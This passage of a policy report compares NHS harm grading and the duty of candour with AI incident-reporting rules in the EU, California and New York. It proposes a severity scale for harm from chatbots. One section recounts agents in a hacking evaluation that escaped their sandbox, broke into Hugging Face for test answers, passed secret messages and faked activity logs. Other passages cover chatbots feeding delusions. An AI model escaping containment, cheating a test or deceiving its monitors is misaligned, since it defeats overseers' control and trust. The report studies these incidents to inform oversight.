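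Throughout, the provider must offer reasonable support. The CQC suggests an interpreter, an advocate, directions to mental health services or details of independent charities, depending on what the person needs. If the patient has died, lacks capacity, or is under 16 and not competent to decide about their care, the provider deals with someone lawfully acting for them. If the provider cannot reach the person, or the person declines to talk, it must record its attempts. The CQC still expects the provider to report the incident through the usual system and investigate.

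Regulation 20 defines the apology as an expression of sorrow or regret. Providers owe it whether or not anyone was at fault, so it is not an admission of liability. NHS Resolution, which manages negligence claims against the NHS, confirms that apologising does not affect a provider's indemnity cover. The CQC adds that people often take legal action because nobody apologised in time. An AI company's lawyers would presumably want the same assurances about liability and indemnity before they let anyone apologise to a distressed user.

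Patients whose harm falls below the threshold are still entitled to honesty. Regulation 20 begins with a general duty to be open with patients about their care, regardless of whether they were harmed. Doctors also have a professional duty, which their regulator, the General Medical Council, enforces. According to the MDU, a medical defence organisation, this duty applies whenever a patient has suffered "harm or distress". The meeting, the letter and the formal apology become compulsory only when the harm reaches the threshold.

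The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) lists the penalties available to the CQC, which can issue warning notices and fines, impose conditions on a provider, remove its registration or prosecute. The CQC can prosecute without first serving a warning notice. It acts against the registered provider or manager and does not judge the performance of individual clinicians. It has no power to give the patient redress.

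The CQC does not investigate every notifiable incident, but it does look for reports that providers have not marked as triggering the duty, even though the descriptions and harm levels suggest they should have. A regulator of AI companies could make the same check only if it also received reports of incidents that the companies had not judged serious.

### Where the grades and the law disagree

NHS England tells staff that an incident triggers the duty of candour if they grade it moderate or above on either scale. For psychological harm, this differs from Regulation 20.

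A patient might be so upset by an error in her care that she cannot work or look after her children for ten days, then recover without treatment. This is moderate harm in LFPSE because the distress affected her normal activities for more than a few days. But it didn't last the 28 days required for prolonged psychological harm under Regulation 20. It also doesn't meet the regulation's separate definition of moderate harm, because she needed no extra treatment.

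An incident graded as low harm can also trigger the duty of candour. Another patient is frightened and unhappy every day for five weeks but goes to work as usual, sees no doctor and gets no diagnosis. None of this meets a test for "moderate" in LFPSE, so the grade is low. But the harm has lasted more than 28 days, so the trust is legally obliged to tell him and apologise.

| Distress after an incident in NHS care | LFPSE grade | Regulation 20 |
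|---|---|---|
| Ten days, normal life disrupted, no treatment | Moderate | Below the threshold |
| Five weeks, normal life continues, no treatment | Low | Meets the threshold |
| Five weeks, two of them off work, one GP visit | Moderate, though it also fits one test for low | Meets the threshold |

The second patient's case is more worrying because a trust that relies on the grade breaks the law without noticing. Telling the first patient what happened goes beyond what the law requires, but does little harm. The LFPSE test is based mainly on disruption and treatment, while the Regulation 20 test is based only on time.

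NHS England and the CQC addressed the differences in a joint statement in late 2024. According to Browne Jacobson, they said that their wording for moderate harm had always differed but that they had never intended different meanings, and that providers should treat LFPSE's moderate physical and psychological harm grades as equivalent to the CQC's thresholds. The CQC planned to seek amendments to Regulations 18 and 20, after a public consultation, to bring the wording closer. Some differences would remain because the regulations apply to so many kinds of provider.

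Progress seems to have been slow. The CQC's text of Regulation 20, last updated in May 2025, still has the 28-day test. CQC's *Our initial response to our public consultation* describes a large consultation that closed in December 2025, but it focused on the frameworks for assessing providers and the methods for inspecting and rating them. The government had to act to keep the duty in force, because the 2014 regulations that contain it were due to expire on 31 March 2025. DHSC's *Changes to regulations relating to the Care Quality Commission* announced a plan to remove that date and review the regulations every five years instead.

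Guidance cannot change a regulation, so a trust that skipped the formal procedure for the ten days of distress would be ignoring national guidance but probably not committing an offence. Browne Jacobson expects many providers to keep applying the duty wherever they already do, and to consider whether to extend it to incidents that meet only the LFPSE definitions.

*Duty of Candour review* (Viggers, 2024), the same firm's submission to the government, reports that many of the delegates consulted found it hard to tell whether harm had reached the threshold. Some providers now just ask whether telling the patient or family is the right thing to do. If it is, they follow the full procedure, even when the law doesn't require it.

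### Scotland and Wales

Regulation 20 applies only in England. Scotland's duty of candour, which began in April 2018 under the Health (Tobacco, Nicotine etc. and Care) (Scotland) Act 2016, uses the same 28-day threshold for psychological harm. Unlike Regulation 20, it requires the harm to be judged by a health professional who was not involved in the incident. Organisations must also publish an annual report on how they carried out the duty, so the public can see some of the information that in England is given only to the patient in private.

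Wales introduced its duty of candour in April 2023. The duty covers unexpected or unintended harm that is more than minimal, where NHS care was or may have been a factor. Digital Health and Care Wales' *What do we mean by moderate or severe harm?* describes moderate harm in much the same words as Regulation 20, and gives the example of a patient who receives a drug despite a recorded allergy and spends four or more days in hospital.

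Welsh law differs more on cause and on what is unexpected. In England a death has to relate directly to the incident, whereas in Wales it is enough that care may have contributed. "Unexpected" also describes the harm in the Welsh wording, but something in the care in the English wording. A case in which a chatbot behaved as designed but unexpectedly distressed someone would therefore fit the Welsh wording more easily.

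### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

Parliament is considering another duty of candour, with a different purpose, in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill. The bill is widely known as the Hillsborough Law, after the football stadium in Sheffield where a crush killed 97 Liverpool fans in 1989. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the supporters.

Under the Bill, public authorities and officials would owe a duty of candour to inquiries, inquests and other investigations. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describes two stages. First, authorities and officials must come forward if they have grounds to believe that their acts or information could be relevant. Then, when the person leading the inquiry directs them to, they must give all the help they reasonably can, without favouring their own position. This includes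 pointing out significant evidence and correcting errors in what they have already supplied.

This duty depends on an inquiry or investigation taking place, not on a harm grade, so it would not help a patient whose five weeks of distress nobody is investigating. The penalties fall much more on individuals than those in Regulation 20. Someone who fails to comply in order to impede an inquiry could go to prison for up to two years, and for the duty to assist, recklessness would be enough without intent. A separate offence would cover public authorities and officials who mislead the public.

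The Bill would apply to health care mainly through investigations. Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* mentions government plans to extend the duty to investigations of serious healthcare incidents, including major maternity reviews. Regulation 20 would continue to govern what a hospital tells its patients.

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill is not yet law. The Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a delay over how it should apply to the intelligence services. In *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, Lawless (2026) expected the Lords to approve it within weeks, but UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* page still listed it as in the Lords on 26 November. The current text was dated 21 October.

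Some private companies, which could include AI developers, would also come under the duty. Clause 4 covers a company that provided a service under a direct contract with a public authority, if the service had a significant impact on the public in connection with the incident under investigation. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of defective software like the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of sub-postmasters. A developer whose model wrongly stopped people's benefits might also be covered. A company that sells a companion chatbot directly to the public has no such contract, so the duty could apply to it in an inquest into a user's death only if it had a responsibility under health and safety law in connection with the death.

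## The case for grading AI incidents as clinical incidents are graded

Under a clinical scale, someone would grade the harm to each person affected by an AI incident, according to how much help that person needs and how long recovery will probably take. If the harm was moderate or worse, the company responsible would have to report it to a regulator and tell the person what happened. The grade would be the same whether the harm came from a software bug, a careless design or behaviour that nobody can explain.

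Grading AI incidents by harm would give very different failures a common measure. A wrongly stopped benefit, a leaked diary and a month of fear after talking to a chatbot have no technical fault in common, but each leaves someone needing help for a while. The measure would also stay useful when developers replace their models, because people harmed by the new ones would still need time to recover. A list of known faults would soon be out of date because models are replaced so often.

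Reporting would start at moderate harm because a higher threshold misses people who suffer badly and then recover. Sir David Dalton and Norman Williams recommended the same starting point for the duty of candour in their 2014 review. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing AI laws are narrower, with the EU's definition of a serious incident leaving out many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard, and the laws in California and New York narrower still.

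Grading the harm to each person separately would also make the records easier to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individuals, three concerned safety tests and three were composite accounts. They estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Nobody could tell from the number of entries how many people were harmed, or how badly.

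The person harmed can also use the information in ways that a regulator can't. A user who learns that a faulty version of a chatbot was agreeing with almost everything people typed may find it easier to let go of a frightening belief, and can show the explanation to a doctor. In a 2018 consultation, people told the CQC that cover-ups and missing apologies had made the original harm worse. Personal accounts like these don't show how often candour helps, but they suggest that silence can cause further harm.

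### Published support for parts of the idea

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to transfer the NHS harm grades and the duty of candour to AI developers, but several authors have argued for parts of such a scheme.

The nearest proposal is in *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and researchers in London that discusses people whose delusions begin or worsen during intensive chatbot use. It suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of side effects from medicines, to record mental health harm from AI. Clinicians would identify cases, developers would use the reports to fix their models, and regulators would check that they had done so. The paper calls for this monitoring to be compulsory and for rules on when companies must notify incidents, but it doesn't propose harm grades or a duty to tell the user.

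*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports of incidents the mandatory rules don't cover, and a separate channel for reports from the public. It also proposes that an independent agency investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for transport accidents in the United States.

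Their main evidence for mandatory reporting comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary scheme collected only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. New York also used its data to write new protocols against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such operations fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, although chance could explain the drop.

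Dixon and Frase left open which incidents companies should have to report. A year later, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) set out what a mandatory report should contain. Psychological harm is one of their seven types of harm. They also want reports to record several factors that bear on severity, including how acute the harm was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company can leave them at least as well off as before. Companies would have to report near misses too.

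Dixon and Frase found that hospitals and transport bodies use severity levels to decide how to respond to an incident, whereas most AI incident databases have no systematic way to assign them. Their proposed reporting form includes a field for severity, but they leave the design of a severity scale to later work.

Others have borrowed from medicine more loosely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends "adverse event reporting", a term common in drug and vaccine monitoring, with reports from developers and users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to share anonymised records of adverse events with researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, defines incident reporting more narrowly as formal notification to a government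 body, so a company could report an incident fully without contacting the user.

Researchers also use clinical grades to rate the harm a model's answers might cause. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) applies the World Health Organization's classes, from "none" to "death", to mistaken clinical advice that a model might repeat. When two raters disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe grade. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses a seven-point scale, with harm from which recovery is possible at four and harm involving hospitalisation at six. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) rates mental health advice on five levels that separate reversible harm from long-term decline. These scales rate possible harm from an answer, so they don't show that anyone could grade actual harm to users, but they do suggest that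 recovery and loss of function are workable markers of severity outside a hospital.

### A severity scale for AI incidents

The scale below is illustrative, and no regulator has adopted or tested it. It combines the LFPSE tests for disruption and recovery with the 28-day threshold in Regulation 20. A case counts as "low" only if it meets every test in the box. Meeting one test is enough for "moderate" or "severe", and the grader chooses the highest grade that applies. These rules remove the overlaps in the NHS psychological scale.

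| Type of harm | Low (all of these) | Moderate (any of these) | Severe (any of these) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological harm | Distress likely to pass within 28 days; normal life disrupted for no more than a few days; no need for more than one visit to a health professional | Distress on most days for at least 28 days; normal life disrupted for more than a few days; a need for a course of treatment; a new or clearly worse mental illness | Disruption, treatment or illness likely to last more than six months; more than two weeks of inpatient care |
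| Financial loss | Hardship for no more than a few days; no outside help needed | Hardship for more than a few days; outside help needed to recover money or manage debt | Hardship likely to last more than six months; loss of a home, a business or the main source of income |
| Loss of privacy or dignity | Nothing intimate or dangerous exposed; normal life disrupted for no more than a few days; no outside help needed | Intimate or dangerous information, or a sexual fake, seen by someone else; normal life disrupted for more than a few days; outside help needed to remove the material | Intimate or dangerous material spread too widely to remove; violence or the loss of a job or home as a result; disruption likely to last more than six months |
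| Dependence on a chatbot | Sleep, work, self-care or relationships disrupted for less than 28 days; the person can cut down without help | The same disruption for at least 28 days; the person cannot cut down without help | Disruption likely to last more than six months; loss of a job, a place in education or essential care as a result |

Physical injuries would stay on the NHS physical scale, so a suicide to which a chatbot may have contributed would be "fatal" there.

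For psychological harm, the 28-day boundary removes the mismatch between the LFPSE grade and the legal duty. Someone who is frightened for five weeks but keeps going to work would now be graded as having moderate harm. The table uses "most days" where Regulation 20 uses "continuous", because one good week shouldn't restart the count. The six-month boundary comes from LFPSE, and the test for inpatient care comes from the NHS physical scale. A regulator should treat the 28-day boundary as provisional because its origins are administrative.

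The table grades financial loss by hardship, although a fixed sum would be simpler, because £300 could be trivial to one person and a month's food to another. "Hardship" means going without essentials or borrowing to pay for them. A payment that the company quickly refunds may cause a few days of hardship, whereas longer hardship can lead to debts that outlast the original error. A wealthy investor's large loss would still count as "moderate" without hardship if a lawyer had to recover the money, which seems reasonable. "Severe" covers losses that a refund may come too late to repair, such as a repossessed home.

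Recovery time works less well for privacy, because people can't unlearn what they have seen. The boundary between low and moderate harm therefore depends mainly on what was leaked. A leaked psychiatric history would be moderate at once, but a leaked shopping list would not, even if it reached the same number of people. "Dangerous" information includes a home address given to a stalker. The harm becomes severe when nobody can realistically remove the material, because the person may keep encountering it for years. The harm counts even if the person doesn't know about the exposure or feel distressed by it. This differs from the NHS psychological scale, on which harm to a patient who never learned of an indignity would be graded "none".

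Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, because a housebound person might talk to a chatbot all afternoon and be better for it. Clinicians would learn more by asking patients, as Au Yeung and colleagues suggest, how AI use affects their work, relationships and self-care, and how they respond to periods without it. The 28-day boundary allows for a short burst of enthusiasm, but an inability to cut down is a reason for concern sooner. Dependence is severe if it lasts for more than six months or causes a loss that stopping won't automatically reverse. Graders couldn't rely on users to complain, because some users in reported cases willingly handed more and more decisions to a chatbot.

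### Which clinical markers carry over

Of the NHS criteria for grading harm, the effect on a person's normal life carries over best to AI incidents. An employee of a software company can ask whether someone is sleeping, working and seeing friends without knowing how to diagnose an illness. Expected recovery time also carries over, as do the NHS practices of revising a grade when better information becomes available and recording severity separately from cause.

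Treatment is a weaker marker. LFPSE staff often know what care a patient has received or will soon get, whereas a chatbot user may live in a country with few therapists or be too ashamed to see one. If the scale counted only treatment received, it would give the same harm a lower grade in people with less access to care. The table therefore refers to the treatment a person needs, which someone with clinical training must judge.

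Diagnosis has similar limits. "AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised disorder, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that existing diagnoses may already fit some of these cases. A person's new diagnosis can still support a higher grade, but the lack of one proves little if they have never seen a psychiatrist.

NHS England tells staff to record a grade of no psychological harm if they are unaware of any. This default is sensible when staff have met the patient, but it would fail for an AI company that has seen only a transcript and knows almost nothing about what happened to the user afterwards. The company's graders would need an "unknown" entry, or its records would contain many reassuring grades based on no information. Whether developers can find such harm and trace it to a model is a separate, difficult question.

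### An adapted duty of candour

The duty described below is also hypothetical. It would apply to incidents that cause moderate harm, severe harm or death, with a separate report to the regulator.

| Step | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Judge the harm | Ask a health professional who did not work on the product to assess any harm to health |
| Choose whom to tell | Tell the person harmed, or someone lawfully acting for them |
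| Make contact | Have a named employee of the company that provided the product offer a call or meeting |
| Give an account | Explain the facts known so far, including the model version and which safeguards worked or failed |
| Apologise | Express sorrow or regret, whether or not anyone was at fault |
| Offer support | Match the help to the harm, and not make it depend on dropping a complaint |
| Follow up | Send the account and apology in writing, then the results of further enquiries |
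| Record failed contact | Keep a record of attempts to reach the person, and still report and investigate |

Suppose the frightened chatbot user complains three days after the last conversation. If the professional expects the distress to continue for 28 days, or the user has already missed a week of work, the harm is moderate and the duty of candour begins. If the professional expects a quick recovery, the grade is low for now. The company would then ask permission to call again after 28 days and raise the grade if the user was still unwell.

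An AI company might object that it has no clinical relationship with its users. Unlike a hospital, which examines its patients and keeps their records, it may know a user only by an email address. Most users don't expect care from it.

But the duty of candour depends less on a doctor's relationship with a patient than this suggests. It falls on the organisation, and it can apply when a care home resident falls with no staff nearby. It exists to give people facts about their own harm that they couldn't otherwise get. An AI company holds such facts, including which version was running and whether other users had the same problem. Companies also invite trust. Au Yeung and colleagues describe systems that increasingly mimic human traits to deepen engagement, which makes it awkward for their makers to insist that users are merely customers.

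Under English private law, the objection is stronger in some cases than in others. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has stated that developers could be liable if they have created a "source of danger". CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that, under the taskforce's earlier draft, a claimant for purely financial loss generally needs a "special relationship" in which the other side assumed responsibility. Parliament could create a duty to explain without first settling who must pay compensation, because explaining is a much lighter duty. It would be easier to justify for a companion app than for a general model that answers one question about tax.

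When one company builds an app on another's model, the user may never have heard of the model's developer. The app's provider should therefore contact the user, and the developer should supply the technical facts. The two would investigate together, as the CQC expects of care providers that both contributed to a patient's harm.

A severity scale doesn't define what counts as an incident, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Deliberate misuse makes the problem harder because Regulation 20 covers only unintended or unexpected incidents. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account intends the harm, and the software may work as designed.

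In Regulation 20, "unintended" refers to the provider's care. For AI, the nearest equivalent is what the developer meant its product to do. If the developer bans impersonation and its safeguards fail, the resulting fraud is unintended from the developer's side. On its own, though, this test would reward carelessness, because a company that never tried to prevent voice cloning could say that nothing unexpected had happened.

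A regulator could avoid this by setting minimum standards and treating any breach as an incident, whatever the company intended. That rule would cover a companion chatbot that feeds a user's delusions, even if it is working as designed. It would exclude a chatbot that correctly urges someone to have a lump checked, even if the user then spends five weeks in fear.

The company would owe the explanation and apology to the pensioner, not the fraudster. A harder case is a suicidal user who gets round a safeguard by pretending to write a novel. Regulation 20 has no exception for patients who contribute to their own injury. A good argument against adding one for AI incidents is that the people most determined to get round a safeguard may be the most unwell. Dixon and Frase would record misuse as a contributing factor, which keeps these cases in the data and helps investigators learn from them.

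Regulation 20 protects people who use a service, but AI can harm people who have never used the product. If someone generates a sexual fake of a colleague, the developer may know which account made the image but not who appears in it. Dixon and Frase propose recording whether the people affected were users, which would at least show how often non-users are harmed.

Some third parties are easier to reach. Dixon and Frase give the example of a facial recognition system that disproportionately misidentified women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers as likely shoplifters. Those shoppers hadn't chosen to use the system, but they were in the shop, so the retailer had a chance to inform anyone its staff stopped.

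The duty to the colleague in the fake image should begin when the company can identify her from information it already holds or someone sends it. She might complain herself, or the police or a website might pass on her name. The company shouldn't search the internet for her face, because that would intrude on many other people's privacy. Until it knows who she is, it can preserve the evidence, report the incident and alert any site it knows is hosting the image.

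Health care providers rarely fail to reach the person they need to tell, but AI companies probably often would in cases involving fake images. Candour towards third parties would therefore rely heavily on complaints, and the public reporting channel that Dixon and Frase recommend would matter more here than anywhere else in the scheme. Some fakes have no individual victim to tell, so a company could report them only to an authority. In 2023, for example, a false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the US stock market.

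A developer often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It can still tell the user promptly what happened, because Regulation 20 requires an account of only the facts known at the time. The company could show the user the relevant messages, explain which safeguard failed and admit that it doesn't yet know why. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that secure conversation logs could help investigators as flight recorders do, but they warn of the risk to privacy. Companies would create a new danger for users if they kept every intimate conversation in case they later had to explain one.

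A trained company employee should contact the user, taking clinical advice if the user seems unwell, and the chatbot shouldn't write the apology. Some people with delusions linked to chatbots believe that the AI is conscious or even godlike, and an unexpected automated message from its maker might strengthen that belief.

Companies would want legal protection before apologising. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm is unsure whether this will hold in practice. That assurance covers reports to authorities, so apologies to users would need separate protection. A British statute could provide it in British courts, but a developer might still worry about how a court in California would treat the same apology.

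Support would depend on the harm. A distressed user may need directions to mental health services and a copy of the conversation to show a doctor, while someone in debt may need a letter telling the bank about the error. Someone shown in a fake image needs help getting it removed. A free month's subscription would be wrong for a dependent user, but suddenly closing the account could cause fresh distress, so the company might offer to limit use gradually and help the user find human company.

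## The case for requiring reports only of serious or catastrophic outcomes

Supporters of a narrow reporting duty would require developers to report little beyond deaths, serious injuries and major damage. A company could then tell quickly whether it has to report, and the authority would have time to act on the reports it receives. With a clinical scale, by contrast, someone at the company would have to predict how long a stranger's distress will last, and the authority would get many more reports, perhaps nine times as many, judging by the CQC's 2013 estimate for the duty of candour.

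A death or a wrecked power station leaves evidence that the company, the regulator and a court can all check, while a user's distress often leaves none. A company that fails to report can face a penalty, and it seems harsh to fine it for misjudging the emotional state of someone it has never met. A list of grave outcomes also costs little to apply, since nobody has to telephone users or hire clinicians to grade the harm.

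Officials tend to stress that limiting reports to serious incidents protects the regulator's attention. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the focus on serious incidents has "an important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action from them. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state's law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An official analysis for the California State Assembly said reporting was meant to track and address "severe or high-risk events" in good time.

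A narrow duty may also protect privacy, although its supporters seldom make this argument. A full incident report under the EU's code for general-purpose models includes the inputs that led to the harmful output. For a companion chatbot, those inputs may be extremely personal. If companies had to report every case of moderate distress, far more of these conversations would end up in government files.

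Most of these supporters are thinking of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and they say little about psychological harm. The laws they have produced also differ more than the phrase "serious incident" suggests.

### The EU's list of outcomes

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

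- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two duties use this definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, to report incidents to a national market surveillance authority. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, to report them to the Commission's AI Office. A companion chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 55 is more relevant to the frightened user, but it applies only if the app runs on one of those models.

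The Act doesn't define serious harm to health. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 takes its criteria from the rules on medical devices. Serious harm can include a life-threatening illness, a temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, a condition that requires a hospital stay, and treatment to prevent a life-threatening illness or an impairment. It can also include a "serious psychological disease", meaning one that keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

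The draft guidance sets a lower threshold for "serious" harm than the NHS scales set for "severe" harm. Suppose a user becomes psychotic after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, spends four nights in hospital and recovers within three months. An NHS grader would call the psychological harm moderate, because both the treatment and the recovery took less than six months. Under the draft guidance it would be serious, because the person needed hospital care. The guidance also sets no minimum duration for a psychological disease, so a month of being too ill to work could count.

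The word "disease" is the main obstacle for the user who had five bad weeks. If a doctor diagnosed an anxiety disorder and the user couldn't work, the harm would seem to qualify. If the user saw no doctor, the company could argue that the distress was not a disease. If the user was frightened every day but kept working, the harm would almost certainly not qualify, although it would meet the 28-day test in Regulation 20.

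Some of the EU's other outcomes are also less clear-cut than supporters of a short list might hope. Article 3(49) doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious, but the Commission would have providers report only significant, large-scale interference with those rights. Its test for property damage is whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose. The Commission also says the amount of damage isn't decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Companies could dispute how to apply these criteria as much as clinicians could dispute distress.

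The September 2025 guidance is a draft and covers only high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for those systems, which would in practice delay Article 73 too. Article 55 is a separate duty with its own timetable.

### Deadlines for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The deadlines are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary. According to act legal, the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

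| Initial report due within | If the model's involvement led to |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to mental or physical health, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment |

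Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The time allowed for reporting starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm is enough, even without proof.

The deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. A developer has five times as long to report a death as to report a failed power grid, probably because a quick warning may stop a blackout from spreading but can't help someone who has died. The same reasoning would support a short deadline when a user's mental health crisis is getting worse, yet serious mental harm has the longest deadline.

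The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the person or group affected, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. An incident is resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to reduce the risks behind it.

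A developer that signs the Code of Practice therefore has to describe the victim to the AI Office, as far as it can, but doesn't have to contact the victim. It must tell users about any channels they can use to report serious incidents, though this helps only people who already suspect the model harmed them.

### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. CalMatters (2025) described the law as targeting only companies with $500 million in annual revenue, but that limit applies only to some of the law's other duties.

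The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes deception during an evaluation meant to elicit it.

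SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds set the scale of harm only for incidents in which such a risk materialises. An incident involving stolen weights or loss of control qualifies if it injures one person. Deception by a model qualifies even if nobody is hurt, provided the model's behaviour makes a catastrophe on that scale more likely.

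The definition of catastrophic risk also requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

These conditions mean that SB 53 excludes some of the gravest individual harms as well as moderate ones. Under the EU's definition, an AI system that contributes to a suicide has caused a serious incident because someone has died. SB 53 doesn't require a report for that reason alone. If a chatbot running normally on the developer's servers encouraged a user's suicide, there would be no stolen weights and no deception of the developer. The developer would have to report the death only if the chatbot's behaviour counted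 as a loss of control, a term the law doesn't define.

The law covers almost no psychological harm. "Bodily injury" seems to exclude it. "Serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk might include severe psychiatric illness, but only if a single incident of one of the listed kinds affected more than 50 people.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must state the date, why the incident qualifies, what happened in plain terms, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in confidence, through a portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial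 Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

Legislators made the law this narrow on purpose. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a copy of an Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments made some kinds of incident count only if they result in harm. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### The first test of SB 53

The law's first public test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in a closed environment and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and look for the answers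 to the hacking test.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It clearly did not qualify as three of the four kinds of incident, because there was no known death or injury and no sign of $1 billion in damage. A supporter of narrow triggers could say that the law worked as intended and made it clear that no report was required.

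The deception category is less clear. Mission Local reports that an outside investigation by the research group METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring. SB 53 excludes only evaluations meant to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED says it does. A better reason not to report may be that the deception didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that at least as much as two nurses might disagree about a harm grade.

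The law is clear about confirmed physical harm but not about dangerous behaviour. Critics also object that waiting for confirmed harm misses the warning that dangerous behaviour provides.

California has since begun to reconsider. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a tougher bill he vetoed in 2024, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

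*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's general approach. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed, but a law that makes companies disclose evidence can inform better rules later. The report also concludes that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This is a problem for a narrow trigger, because the law will gather little evidence if hardly any incidents meet its threshold.

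### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, list the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 and use the same figures for catastrophic risk. Its reporting deadline is much shorter than SB 53's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, a developer must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of deciding that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. As in California, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

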